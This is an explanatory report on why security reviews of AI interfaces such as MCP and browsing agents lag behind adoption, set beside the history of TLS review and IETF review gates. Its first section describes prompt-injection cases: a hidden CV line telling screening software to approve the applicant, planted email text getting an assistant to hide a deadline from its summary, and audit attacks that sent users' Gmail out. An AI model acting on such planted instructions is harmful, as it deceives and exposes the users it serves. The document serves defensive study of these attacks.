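# Why safety audits of new AI interfaces arrive after mass adoption

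## What counts as a late audit, and how the delay is measured

Since 2023, AI companies have released several products and specifications that let language models act on outside systems. They include ChatGPT plugins, web-browsing agents, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and agent skills. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps and calls software tools as it goes. MCP is an open specification for connecting AI applications to tools and data, and agent skills are folders of instructions that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Researchers have usually published the first thorough security review of each after its release, and often after it had gained a very large number of users.

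Each is an AI interface, a product feature or specification through which a language model reads from or acts on outside systems. Much of the technology is ordinary. An MCP server, the program that offers tools to an AI application, is a web API, a set of requests that one program can send another over the web. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page for security testers, treats it as open to the same flaws as any other API. One such flaw is a tool that is missing from a user's list but still runs when that user calls it. The new problem is that a language model, rather than code a programmer wrote in advance, decides what to do with the data that comes back, and a language model cannot reliably tell data from instructions.

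### How data turns into an instruction

Prompt injection is text planted in content a model reads that the model then treats as instructions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a harmless example in the centre's December 2025 blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses software built on a language model to score whether CVs meet a job's requirements. The software pastes each CV below the developer's fixed scoring instruction and sends both to the model as a single prompt. One candidate has added a line in hidden type asking the software to approve the application. Nothing in the prompt enforces the difference between the developer's instruction and the candidate's, so the model may act on the candidate's. The recruiter sees the recommendation and has no particular reason to doubt it.

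The candidate never accessed the recruiter's system. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker only needs to put content where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a database record. In the CV case, the worst result is a wasted interview, because the software can only assign scores. If the same model is connected to tools, the damage is no longer limited in this way. David C advises designers to plan for the worst that could happen if the attacker controlled those tools directly.

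Engineers have fixed this confusion before in other systems. Old telephone switches took control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, describes how the phone system ended this in the 1980s by moving commands to a separate channel. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form field, such as the one for a name, has a similar remedy. A parameterised query keeps the command separate from the user's input, so the database never runs the input as a command.

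Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which removes the problem. The developer's text and a stranger's text both arrive as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from all of them together. Some researchers are trying to build the separation into the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model, so that data and instructions look different from the start. The resulting models separated the two much better and resisted more attacks on standard tests, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

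Models have nevertheless become much harder to fool, so 2023 figures don't describe the problem in late 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and text planted in a marketing message gets the assistant to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An attack counted only if the assistant took the intended action and its final answer gave no sign of the attack. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which is more than most real attackers would know, so the organisers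 treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

By July 2026 the best figures were lower still. The Decoder reported that in Anthropic's own testing, no attack on a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the firm that hosted the competition, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. But in June, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, still called the problem unresolved. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams breaking AI agents within ten days through one shared flaw. These findings are compatible with the low figures because a vendor's score covers only the attacks and settings in its own test, and outside teams can try others.

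Figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, show how much the setting matters. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, attackers had broken through 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards in place. Newer models have overtaken those numbers, but the gap between the two settings is the reason to date interface reviews separately from model tests, since a model's good result in one product is weak evidence about the next product built on it.

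### Five dates

Security researchers have recorded the stages of a software flaw's life for decades. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) traces a flaw from birth through discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity and scripting (when someone automates the attack) to death. Five dates are enough for an AI interface, and they apply to the whole interface rather than to one flaw in it.

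*Release* is the day outsiders can first use the interface. Arbaugh and his colleagues used a similar convention, not counting a flaw while it exists only in internal development and testing. Staged launches make the date a little less clear, since a vendor may offer a research preview to some users months before everyone gets the product.

*First disclosure* is the first public report of a specific flaw. A workable rule, from Clark, Frei and colleagues' *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), is to date it to the earliest day a recognised source made the information freely available. The date of discovery would be more informative, but it is often unknowable because the finder may never reveal the flaw.

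Clark and colleagues also provide a baseline. Across 700 releases of 38 widely used software packages, the median time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw was 110 days, with a range of one day to more than three years. In 62% of releases, that first wait was longer than the wait between the first flaw and the second. They attribute this mainly to the time attackers need to learn a new system, and releases that reused old code had shorter first waits. Some delay is therefore normal even when nobody has been careless, and a few months without a reported flaw is poor evidence of safety. The first wait is probably shorter for AI interfaces than for most new software, since an attacker who has learned prompt injection on one of them already knows a good deal about the next.

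*First systematic review* is the publication date of the first security study that sets out a threat model and a method and covers either the whole interface or a large sample of what people have built on it. A threat model describes who might attack, what they can do and what must be protected. A blog post that demonstrates a single attack counts as a disclosure, because it doesn't examine the rest of the interface.

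*Wide adoption* is the least precise of the five. It has no natural threshold, and the evidence is usually a company's count of users, installations or servers, which shows when the company announced the figure, not when use began to grow quickly.

*First fix* is the first change to the product or specification that closes a reported flaw or limits what an attacker can reach through it. For prompt injection, the first fix will nearly always be a limit of this kind, because the underlying weakness is one that David C doubts anyone will ever fully mitigate. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, distinguishes a fix that is ready from one that is deployed. The vendor of a hosted product can prepare and deploy a fix in an afternoon, sometimes without telling anyone. To deploy a fix to a specification, each organisation that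 built on the old text has to change its own software.

An old case shows how long that second stage can take. In February 1996, Jennifer Myers disclosed a flaw in phf, a staff-directory script that came with two web servers, and advisories explained the correction within weeks. In the data that Arbaugh and colleagues drew from CERT/CC's files, reported break-ins did not rise much until that August, and they continued until November 1998.

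### Four kinds of audit

Vendors run or pay for pre-release testing, and may or may not publish the results. Anthropic, for example, published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at launch. The card covers prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing, and states that Anthropic ran most of the model's evaluations in-house.

In a commissioned audit, an outside firm examines the product under contract, and the client normally has a say in what becomes public. Perplexity, an AI search company, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the AI features of its Comet browser before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the auditors divided the system into two trust zones, the user's machine and Perplexity's servers, and traced how the assistant's tools could carry data between them. They used this analysis to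 build several working attacks, each of which sent a user's Gmail messages to an outside server after the user asked for a summary of a web page. Perplexity's head of security credits the work with closing those gaps before launch. The testing took place in April 2025, and the public account appeared in February 2026.

Research counts as independent here if the vendor neither pays nor directs the people who do it, even if they have interests of their own. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, reported a prompt injection flaw in Comet while working for Brave, which makes a rival browser and was developing its own browsing agent. Brave's interest does not make the finding wrong. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran is a mixed case, because it received money from AI laboratories and the UK's AI Security Institute, and the paper had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and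 Meta.

A government advisory is a public agency's warning to users or developers. It can reach people who never read security research, but it doesn't have to involve any new testing. The NCSC post is similar but less formal, and it warns about a class of flaw without assessing any one interface.

### Delay and exposure

The review delay is the date of the first published systematic review minus the interface's release date. It is negative if the review came out first. The measure is simple and comparable across interfaces, but it doesn't account for how many people used an interface before it was reviewed.

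Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, his newsletter, had a name for what is missing. He called the period in which attackers can use a flaw its window of exposure, and measured the window as the area under a curve of danger over time. A version suited to fast-growing products replaces danger with users:

$$E = \sum_{d=1}^{F} U(d)$$

Here $U(d)$ is the number of users on day $d$ after release, $F$ is the number of days until the first fix, and $E$ is measured in user-days. Two hypothetical interfaces, each gaining a constant number of users per day, show the difference this makes.

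| | Interface A (invented) | Interface B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| New users per day | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Review delay | 20 days | 180 days |
| First fix | day 30 | day 240 |
| Users on the day of the fix | 3,000,000 | 240,000 |
| Exposure | 46.5 million user-days | 28.9 million user-days |

Reviewers reached A nine times sooner than B, yet A still exposed more than twelve times as many people and accumulated 1.6 times the user-days. Acting earlier also prevents more exposure when adoption is faster. If review and fix had both come ten days earlier, A would have avoided 25.5 million user-days and B about 2.4 million. The effect is stronger when the number of users grows by doubling. After several doublings, about half of an interface's total exposure to date has occurred in the most recent doubling period.

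The exposure sum runs until the fix, not the review, and either can come first. A vendor who repairs a flaw in the second week, after a single disclosure, keeps exposure to that flaw small even if no systematic review appears for a year. Any flaws the disclosure did not mention remain open.

User-days are a crude measure of danger. They count someone who asks an agent about the weather the same as someone who has connected it to a company mailbox. They also count every day equally, although in Schneier's account the danger jumps when a flaw becomes public and again when somebody publishes a tool to exploit it. He also noted that sometimes no fix is possible. The window then never closes, and $E$ is meaningful only for the particular attacks a vendor has blocked.

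### Where the method can mislead

Trail of Bits examined Comet before launch, but outsiders could not read its findings until February 2026. Until then, they would have had to record Comet as having no published commissioned audit. The delay is negative if measured using the date of the work, and positive if measured using the date of publication. For most interfaces only the publication date is available, so the measured delays probably overstate how long vendors went without any review. They better reflect how long users and outside developers went without a review they could read.

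The other weakness is the word "first", since which audit came first depends on what counts as systematic. A vendor's system card could count, with a delay of zero, if it set out a threat model and a method for testing the interface as well as scores for the model. If the audit must come from an outside reviewer, the system card doesn't count, and the measured delay might be a year longer. Reviews also go out of date, because vendors replace the model behind an interface every few months. A study of the old combination may overstate the risks of the new one, or understate them if the vendor has added tools.

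## TLS, 1995 to 2026: from review after release to review before it

Software designers were releasing interfaces first and reviewing them later well before language models existed. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic, was developed this way for nearly two decades. Its designers then moved review ahead of release for the version they published in 2018.

TLS sets up a private channel between a client, usually a web browser, and a server. During the handshake, the two sides agree on encryption methods and secret keys, and the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. The record protocol then uses those keys to encrypt the data and detect tampering. Both must work even against an attacker who controls the network and can read, change, delete or replay any message.

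Netscape released the protocol in 1995 as Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) and followed it with SSL 3.0 in 1996. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes internet standards, then took it over and renamed it TLS. The IETF published its first version, TLS 1.0, in 1999. Version 1.1 followed in 2006, and version 1.2 came two years later.

### Design, release, break, patch

*Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (Paterson and van der Merwe, 2016) describes the history of these versions as a cycle of design, release, break and patch. The IETF's TLS working group published a version, researchers broke it, and the group then issued an extension or changed the next version. Two attacks show why the patches often failed to last.

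Daniel Bleichenbacher published the first in 1998. In the RSA form of the handshake, the client chooses a secret value from which both sides derive their keys. It pads the value to the length of the server's RSA key and encrypts the result with the server's public key. The padding rules, PKCS #1 v1.5, require the padded block to begin with the bytes 0 and 2. A server running SSL 3.0 returned a distinctive error message when a decrypted block broke the rules.

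Suppose an attacker has recorded an encrypted block $c = m^e \bmod n$, where $m$ is the padded secret and $(n, e)$ is the server's public key. The attacker can't decrypt $c$, but can pick a number $s$ and send the server $c \cdot s^e \bmod n$, which decrypts to $ms \bmod n$. If no padding error comes back, the decrypted block begins with 0 and 2, so

$$2B \le (ms \bmod n) < 3B, \qquad B = 2^{8(k-2)}$$

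where $k$ is the length of $n$ in bytes. This limits $m$ to certain ranges. The attacker uses those ranges to choose the next $s$, and repeats the process until only one value of $m$ remains. The server has acted as a padding oracle: it never reveals the secret, but it answers enough yes-or-no questions for the attacker to work it out.

The working group responded with a two-paragraph note in TLS 1.0. A server that received a badly padded block should carry on with a random value in place of the secret, so that the attacker would see no padding error. This works only if the server behaves the same way, and takes the same time, whether or not the padding is correct. *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (Van der Merwe, 2018), a doctoral thesis, lists several later papers that each found a new way to tell the two cases apart. One of them described the 2016 DROWN attack, which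 broke TLS connections to servers that also still supported SSL 2.0. The IETF had formally retired SSL 2.0 in 2011, but about 3.5% of roughly 150,000 surveyed servers still accepted it in February 2018.

A newer padding scheme would have removed the problem more thoroughly, and a version of it hardened against a known attack was ready by the time TLS 1.1 came out in 2006. The group kept the old scheme so that new software could still connect to old software. Van der Merwe presumes that confidence in the patch also played a part. In July 2026, 28 years after Bleichenbacher's paper, the IETF banned RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2. The standard that contains the ban, *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026), explains that variants of Bleichenbacher's attack appear every few years because programmers find the countermeasure hard to implement correctly. One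 vulnerable server also endangers every other server that uses the same RSA key.

The second attack, BEAST, used a weakness that cryptographers had known about for 16 years. TLS 1.0 could encrypt data in cipher block chaining (CBC) mode, which mixes each block of plaintext $P_i$ with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it under the key $K$:

$$C_i = E_K(P_i \oplus C_{i-1})$$

The first block of a record has no previous block, so it needs a starting value, $IV$. TLS 1.0 used the last ciphertext block of the previous record, which an eavesdropper had already seen. To check whether a secret block $P_j$ equals a guess $G$, an attacker can get the browser to send the block $G \oplus C_{j-1} \oplus IV$. The $IV$ cancels out, and the browser transmits $E_K(G \oplus C_{j-1})$. If this matches the recorded block $C_j$, the guess was right.

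Guessing a whole block at once is infeasible. In 2011 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo made the attack practical by running malicious JavaScript in the victim's browser. An attacker can adjust the length of each request so that only one unknown byte of a login cookie falls in the block, which leaves at most 256 guesses. The attacker then moves on to the next byte. Duong and Rizzo also needed a previously unknown browser flaw to control exactly what the browser sent.

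Phillip Rogaway had pointed out the underlying weakness in 1995, four years before TLS 1.0 adopted the design. The working group removed it in TLS 1.1, five years before BEAST, but many servers and browsers stayed on the old version. In February 2018, about 90% of surveyed sites still supported TLS 1.0.

Many operators responded to BEAST by switching to RC4, a cipher that doesn't use CBC, although researchers had known for a decade that its output was not quite random. In 2013, an attack on RC4 in TLS needed about 17 billion ($2^{34}$) encryptions of the same cookie. By 2015, van der Merwe and two colleagues could recover passwords with good success rates using 17 million to 268 million ($2^{24}$ to $2^{28}$) encryptions. The IETF prohibited RC4 in TLS that year.

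### Why the weaknesses stayed

Van der Merwe's main explanation is that the people who built and ran TLS wanted to see a working attack before they would replace a weak design. For example, after Serge Vaudenay found a padding oracle in the padding used with CBC mode, TLS 1.1's designers told implementers to make good and bad records take about the same time to process. They knew that a small timing difference remained but believed nobody could exploit it. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson did. The definitive fix took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library. Van der Merwe argues that, in hindsight, replacing the design earlier would have taken less work overall.

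The working group was only partly responsible for these delays. It had removed several weak options years before someone attacked them, and could not make anyone upgrade.

Early review did not always prevent later attacks. David Wagner and Bruce Schneier published an analysis of SSL 3.0 in 1996, the year of its release, so the protocol's review delay was close to zero. They warned of attacks that exploit confusion between key-exchange methods, but their paper contained no practical attack. Van der Merwe concludes that later designers either forgot the warning or ignored it. In 2015, Logjam, an attack from the same broad family, broke connections to servers that still accepted deliberately weak 1990s-era keys.

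From 2008 onwards, researchers published mathematical proofs that the TLS handshake was secure, but these also had gaps. An early one left out authentication, another covered a simplified version, and none fully considered how the different kinds of handshake interact. In 2009, researchers showed that an attacker could splice their own session onto an honest client's when the two sides renegotiated their keys, and the working group patched this with a mandatory extension. The Triple Handshake attack of 2014 revived the flaw by combining renegotiation with session resumption, the shortcut for clients that have connected before.

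### TLS 1.3 and its drafts

The working group began drafting TLS 1.3 in April 2014 to remove the weaknesses in earlier versions and make connections faster. It wanted speed partly because Google's competing QUIC protocol already let a returning client send data without waiting for a reply. This time the group published a series of drafts and invited researchers to attack them before release. Paterson and van der Merwe call this cycle "design-break-fix-release".

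| Draft | Main changes | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 05 | Removed RSA key exchange, CBC mode, RC4, compression and renegotiation | Dowling and colleagues, and Kohlweiss and colleagues, gave security proofs for draft 05 |
| 07 | Rebuilt the handshake around OPTLS, a protocol by Krawczyk and Wee | Krawczyk and Wee had analysed OPTLS in detail |
| 08 and 09 | Dropped signatures based on the weak hash function MD5 and discouraged those based on SHA-1 | The changes partly answered SLOTH, an attack on TLS 1.2 |
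| 10 | | Cremers and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Dowling and colleagues found it secure in their models |
| 11 | Added client authentication after the handshake | The CELLOS consortium found the initial handshake secure |
| 18 | | Bhargavan and colleagues found that it met its goals, but described a way to replay a client's early data |
| 21 | | Cremers and colleagues found that many handshake modes met their goals, but that a client might not know whether the server had accepted its certificate |

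Even a design with a security proof could acquire a flaw while being adapted for the standard. OPTLS relied on server certificates containing a long-term key of a type that real certificates rarely have. The group worked around this by having the server sign such a key with its ordinary signing key. An attacker who gained access to the signing key even once could then have signed a false long-term key and impersonated the server for a long time. The group changed the design so that the server signs something specific to each session, which requires a new signature for every handshake.

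The clearest case of a review changing the protocol before release came when Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and van der Merwe found a flaw using Tamarin, a program for formal analysis. A researcher describes the protocol's messages and rules in Tamarin's language and states a property that should always hold, such as that only the client and server know the session keys. Tamarin then looks for a sequence of events that violates the property, allowing for any number of participants and sessions and an attacker who controls the network. It may find an attack, prove that none exists within the model, or need a person to guide the proof. The model treats the encryption itself as unbreakable, so the analysis can find errors in the protocol's logic but not in the ciphers.

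Draft 10 met its goals, but the group was also planning to let servers ask a client for a certificate after the handshake had finished. The four researchers added this mechanism to their model and, using Tamarin, found a way to impersonate the client. The attacker runs a malicious server that the client has used before, and also has its own earlier session with an honest server. The attacker resumes both sessions at once and relays the random values between them, so that the two handshakes look the same. When the honest server asks for a certificate, the attacker passes the request to the client. The client signs a summary of the handshake, and the signature is valid on both connections, so the honest server treats the attacker's connection as the client's.

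The researchers found the attack by modelling the mechanism while it was still a proposal. They reported it to the working group, and draft 11 introduced the mechanism with a fix. The client's signature now also covered values that depend on each connection's own keys, so a signature from one connection would fail on the other. Li and colleagues, who were analysing draft 10 at the same time, didn't find the attack, presumably because that draft did not yet officially include the mechanism.

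In February 2016 the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF's work, hosted a workshop called TRON ("TLS Ready or Not?"), where researchers presented their analyses to the people writing and implementing the standard. One team warned about a possible extension that would combine certificates with pre-shared keys, which the two sides already have from earlier contact. The discussions led to simplifications in later drafts, and a smaller meeting followed in May.

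Some findings led to a warning but no change to the protocol. TLS 1.3 lets a returning client send data in its first message, and an attacker can record that data and send it again. The group had never promised to prevent this, because the feature saves time by not waiting for the server. After Bhargavan and colleagues described a case where the replayed data came from an authenticated client, the group added a warning about the danger. The IETF published the finished standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018), in August 2018.

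### What made earlier review possible

The first reason Van der Merwe gives for the earlier review is better tools. In 2008 researchers had few methods that could handle a protocol as complicated as TLS. By 2014 they had mathematical models of secure channels, programs such as Tamarin and ProVerif, and miTLS, a working version of TLS with proofs about its code. A team that had modeled one draft could adapt the model to the next, although large changes still required a lot of new work.

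The working group also used researchers' feedback to make TLS 1.3 easier to analyse. In earlier versions, the handshake used the same keys to protect its own last messages and the user's data, which complicated any proof, so the group separated the two uses.

Researchers' rewards matter for the comparison with AI interfaces. When review came after release, researchers gained most from a high-impact attack on a protocol that millions of people already used. Van der Merwe found that reviewing TLS 1.3 before release was also rewarded, since leading conferences accepted papers about the drafts, even though most of those papers reported that the protocol was secure. The explanation in the thesis is that researchers had come to appreciate how important TLS was. That may be true, but Van der Merwe took part in the work. The years of attacks on TLS 1.2 had also made the subject prominent, an advantage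 that a new protocol would not have.

Paterson and van der Merwe also had reservations about the process, because the drafts changed so quickly that analyses went out of date within months. These changes also make the review delay hard to state as a single figure. Cremers and colleagues published their analysis of draft 10 in May 2016, 27 months before the final standard, but draft 21 was different enough to need a substantially new model. Their analysis of draft 21, published in late 2017, preceded the final standard by about nine months.

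The other complaint was that design began before the requirements were complete. At TRON, almost two years into the work, the group still had no full list of the security properties TLS 1.3 was supposed to have, so researchers had to decide for themselves what to prove. Paterson and van der Merwe suggest that it might have been better to settle the requirements first, then design the protocol, prove it secure and release it. They also consider a competition between rival designs, like the one the US standards agency NIST ran to choose the hash function SHA-3.

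### Keeping review in place after release

TLS has continued to change since version 1.3 was published, because people keep proposing extensions. In January 2024 the working group finished its last call (the final round of comments within the group) on an extension that combines certificates with a pre-shared key. Most participants supported it, but several objected that nobody had formally analysed the change. The chairs conceded that the group had no policy on which changes needed analysis or what counted as proper analysis.

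That March, Deirdre Connolly, one of the chairs, proposed a remedy in *Proposal*, a message to the group's mailing list (Connolly, 2024). Connolly observed that experts were no longer watching every change now that no new version was in development, and suggested that volunteer experts take turns giving a quick opinion on whether a proposed change needed new analysis and how much work that would be. Connolly hoped a supply of ready-made research questions would attract volunteers.

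The result is the Formal Analysis Triage Team, or FATT. According to the IETF TLS Working Group's process page, *tls-fatt*, when the group adopts a draft, the chairs decide whether it needs the team's attention. If so, they ask the team for an assessment, typically within a month, and the team names a "point person" to deal with the group. The team discusses the draft in private and publishes its conclusion, which may recommend no analysis, an update to an existing proof on paper, or a new model in a particular tool. If someone does the analysis, the team is asked to check it during the last call.

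FATT is a weaker check than a review gate because the working group can reject its advice, and a draft can proceed if FATT doesn't answer in reasonable time. FATT also has no duty to do the analysis itself. The IETF TLS Working Group's *TLS FATT*, a set of slides from a later meeting, still listed how to get analyses done as under discussion.

Its record so far is mixed. The extension that prompted the proposal became a standard in July 2026, two and a half years after the last call, as Housley (2026), *TLS 1.3 Extension for Using Certificates with an External Pre-Shared Key*. *Extensions to TLS FATT Process* (Sardar, 2026) reports that it was approved with a small change and no formal analysis. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden who analyses TLS drafts, contrasts it with a proposal to let a computer prove during the handshake what software it is running. Formal analysis found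 vulnerabilities in that design, and the IETF set up a separate working group for the problem.

The sharpest dispute has been over ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should resist attack by quantum computers. One draft uses ML-KEM alone, while a hybrid version already in use runs it alongside the older elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman exchange. The chairs did not send the ML-KEM-only draft to FATT. Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, gave their reasons in February in *Clarification on the FATT Process* (2026). He wrote that ML-KEM fits into a place TLS 1.3 already provides for key exchange, and that FATT's job is to assess changes to the protocol, not the merits of an algorithm. The hybrid had not had a FATT review either. Salowey acknowledged that the chairs should have announced the decision.

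Sardar objected that existing machine-checked proofs depend on a property of Diffie-Hellman that ML-KEM lacks. In Diffie-Hellman, each side combines its own secret with the other's public value, and both get the same result. With ML-KEM, one side creates a key pair and the other uses the public key to send the first side a secret. The process page gives Sardar some support, because it says a change to any part of the protocol that researchers have already modelled would probably go to the team.

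In June 2026, *FATT Chance* (Kobeissi, 2026) supplied the missing proof using ProVerif. It found that ML-KEM alone is secure as long as nobody breaks ML-KEM, while an attacker would have to break both components of the hybrid. If ML-KEM fails when used alone, an attacker can also fake the end of a handshake, so a client may accept a handshake as complete even though the server never took part. One participant on the mailing list objected that a quantum attacker would break the Diffie-Hellman half anyway, leaving the hybrid no stronger than ML-KEM. The proof revealed no attack on the draft, but it gave the group a precise account of each option's risks, although the hybrid had already been deployed.

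Within days, Kobeissi proposed a summary of the results for the ML-KEM draft. Sardar welcomed this but complained about having to write a whole document arguing that the draft deserved a FATT review, when it was FATT's job to decide that. By then the draft had long been disputed. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) counts three working-group last calls and a string of appeals before the IETF's leadership opened the draft to comments from the whole organisation on 30 July.

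Sardar's other complaints concern how FATT runs day to day. A draft on password-based key exchange seemed ready for its last call in March 2026, yet by May the chairs had not announced a point person. Until there is one, ordinary members of the group have nobody on the team to talk to, although a draft's authors can contact it. Sardar also found in March that the chairs had added a member to the team, and could find no sign of consultation or notice. Kobeissi joined the call for more openness. At a meeting that month, Sardar asked the chairs to track each draft's progress through FATT in public. Both critics are closely involved in the ML-KEM dispute, but Salowey's admission about the unannounced decision supports some of their criticism.

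Workload is harder to fix because few people know both TLS and formal methods well, the tools are difficult to learn, and authors sometimes take months to answer an analyst's questions. Sardar wants authors to do more of the preparation by including a threat model, a list of security goals and a diagram in every draft that needs analysis. FATT also belongs only to the TLS working group. Other IETF groups write standards that build on TLS, and Sardar has asked for a safeguard to stop them from bypassing the team.

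## Other review gates in standards bodies, and the flaws they missed

FATT serves a single working group. For everything else, the IETF and other standards bodies rely on review gates, which are steps a draft must pass before publication. At some gates, a draft's own authors consider how attackers might exploit it, while at others, outsiders attack the design. Outside reviews have uncovered deeper flaws but have usually taken years.

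### The IETF's security section and its directorate

The IETF publishes its standards as RFCs (Requests for Comments), a series that began in 1969. Since October 1993 every RFC has had to include a section on security considerations, but the original rule was one sentence long and didn't explain what to write. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) provided that explanation ten years later.

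Authors must list the attacks their protocol prevents, those it doesn't prevent, and those they consider out of scope, with reasons. They must consider at least eavesdropping, replay, message tampering, and an attacker who sits between the two parties. They should also describe the risk that remains once the defences are in place, including the risk that programmers will implement the protocol incorrectly. Writing that the protocol should run over TLS isn't enough.

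The guidelines assume an attacker who controls almost everything on the network between two computers but has not compromised either computer. This assumption works well for TLS but poorly for prompt injection, because planted text can arrive unaltered, over a secure connection, from a server the user chose, and do its damage inside the model that reads it. An author could therefore follow the guidelines and still overlook the main weakness of an AI interface.

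A second check comes from the security directorate, a pool of about fifty reviewers who handle roughly 20 documents a month. A secretary assigns drafts in rotation, and reviewers try to finish by the end of the IETF-wide last call, before the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) discusses the draft. They rate each draft from "Ready" to "Not ready". According to the IETF's instructions, the reviews are mainly meant to show the security area directors, who sit on the IESG, which drafts need their attention, and secondarily to improve the drafts. A review cannot block a draft, but it may persuade an IESG member to do so.

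Review before publication can work well. Smyslov (2020) reviewed a draft on delivering security notices over HTTP for a second time and found that the revised draft resolved the concerns from the first review and made TLS mandatory. In January 2012, a participant who wasn't the assigned reviewer sent the IETF a review of RADSEC, which carries network login requests over TLS. RADSEC connections stay open for a long time, which could expose them to an attack like BEAST, so the reviewer asked for a ban on TLS versions before 1.1. The specification published that May includes the ban.

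### What the required section changed

Whitaker, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Thou Shalt Discuss Security*, measured what happened to RFCs after the 1993 rule and again after the 2003 guidelines. They collected 8,437 RFCs spanning 49 years, counted the words in each security section, and searched it for keywords on ten topics from the guidelines. They also trained a classifier to find paragraphs about security anywhere in a document.

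| | Before the rule | Between rule and guidelines | After the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFCs with a security section | 27% | 94% | 99% |
| Average length of the section, in words | 39 | 170 | 324 |
| Average share of the ten topics covered | 0.9% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| Average words about security in the whole RFC | 319 | 952 | 1,277 |

Security discussion also grew outside the required section, where most of it appeared, so authors were not just moving old text under a new heading.

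It's harder to say how much of this the rule caused. The share of RFCs with a security section rose from zero to over 90% in the year before the rule came out, so the rule may have confirmed a habit authors already had, or authors may have known it was coming. The study also has no comparison group, and the internet of the 1990s gave engineers other reasons to worry about security. In a hand-labelled test, the study's classifier found only 56% of the security paragraphs, and only 59% of those it picked out were correct. The section lengths and topic counts don't depend on the classifier.

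Even after the guidelines, the average section touched on only about 1.3 of the ten topics. Mills and McFadden (2020), in *Analyzing Security Considerations*, counted words in the security sections of RFCs from 2003 to 2019 and found no major change in vocabulary, although they had expected new threats to show up in it. Word counts are a crude measure, since careful and careless paragraphs about authentication use much the same words.

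Whitaker and colleagues did not try to show that longer security sections led to safer protocols, which they considered very difficult to test. One of their cases, a 2018 standard for managing network equipment, was close to average by most of the study's measures, but its 115-word security section wrongly stated that the design had no security impact. Other researchers found that the design allowed a denial-of-service attack.

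### Heartbleed

A similar sentence preceded one of the worst security failures on the web. Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams (2012), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension*, added a way for one side of a connection to check that the other is still there. DTLS is a version of TLS for connections that may lose packets. One side sends some data, called the payload, and the other returns an exact copy. Each message contains a one-byte type, a two-byte number $L$ giving the payload's length, the payload itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. The receiver knows the real length $R$ of the whole message, so it can check that

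$$1 + 2 + L + 16 \le R$$

OpenSSL left out this check. An attacker could send a payload of a few bytes and claim that it was 65,535 bytes long. OpenSSL would copy the payload and whatever lay next to it in memory, then send back up to 64 kilobytes. The attacker could repeat this as often as they liked, and the leaked memory could include passwords and the server's private keys.

The OpenSSL project released the version containing the Heartbleed flaw on 14 March 2012 and disclosed the flaw on 7 April 2014. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the top million were initially vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100. They found no evidence of attacks before the disclosure, but attempts began within a day of it and came from almost 700 sources.

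The heartbeat extension had passed IETF review. Its security section stated that the document raised no new considerations beyond those of TLS and DTLS. Gondrom (2011), in *secdir review of draft-ietf-tls-dtls-heartbeat-03*, quoted that sentence and replied, "I agree and have no concerns with the draft." Barnes (2011), in *Telechat Review of draft-ietf-tls-dtls-heartbeat*, reviewed it for the IETF's general area, and a transport specialist also reviewed it. The sentence remained in Seggelmann and colleagues' December 2011 draft, which the IESG approved.

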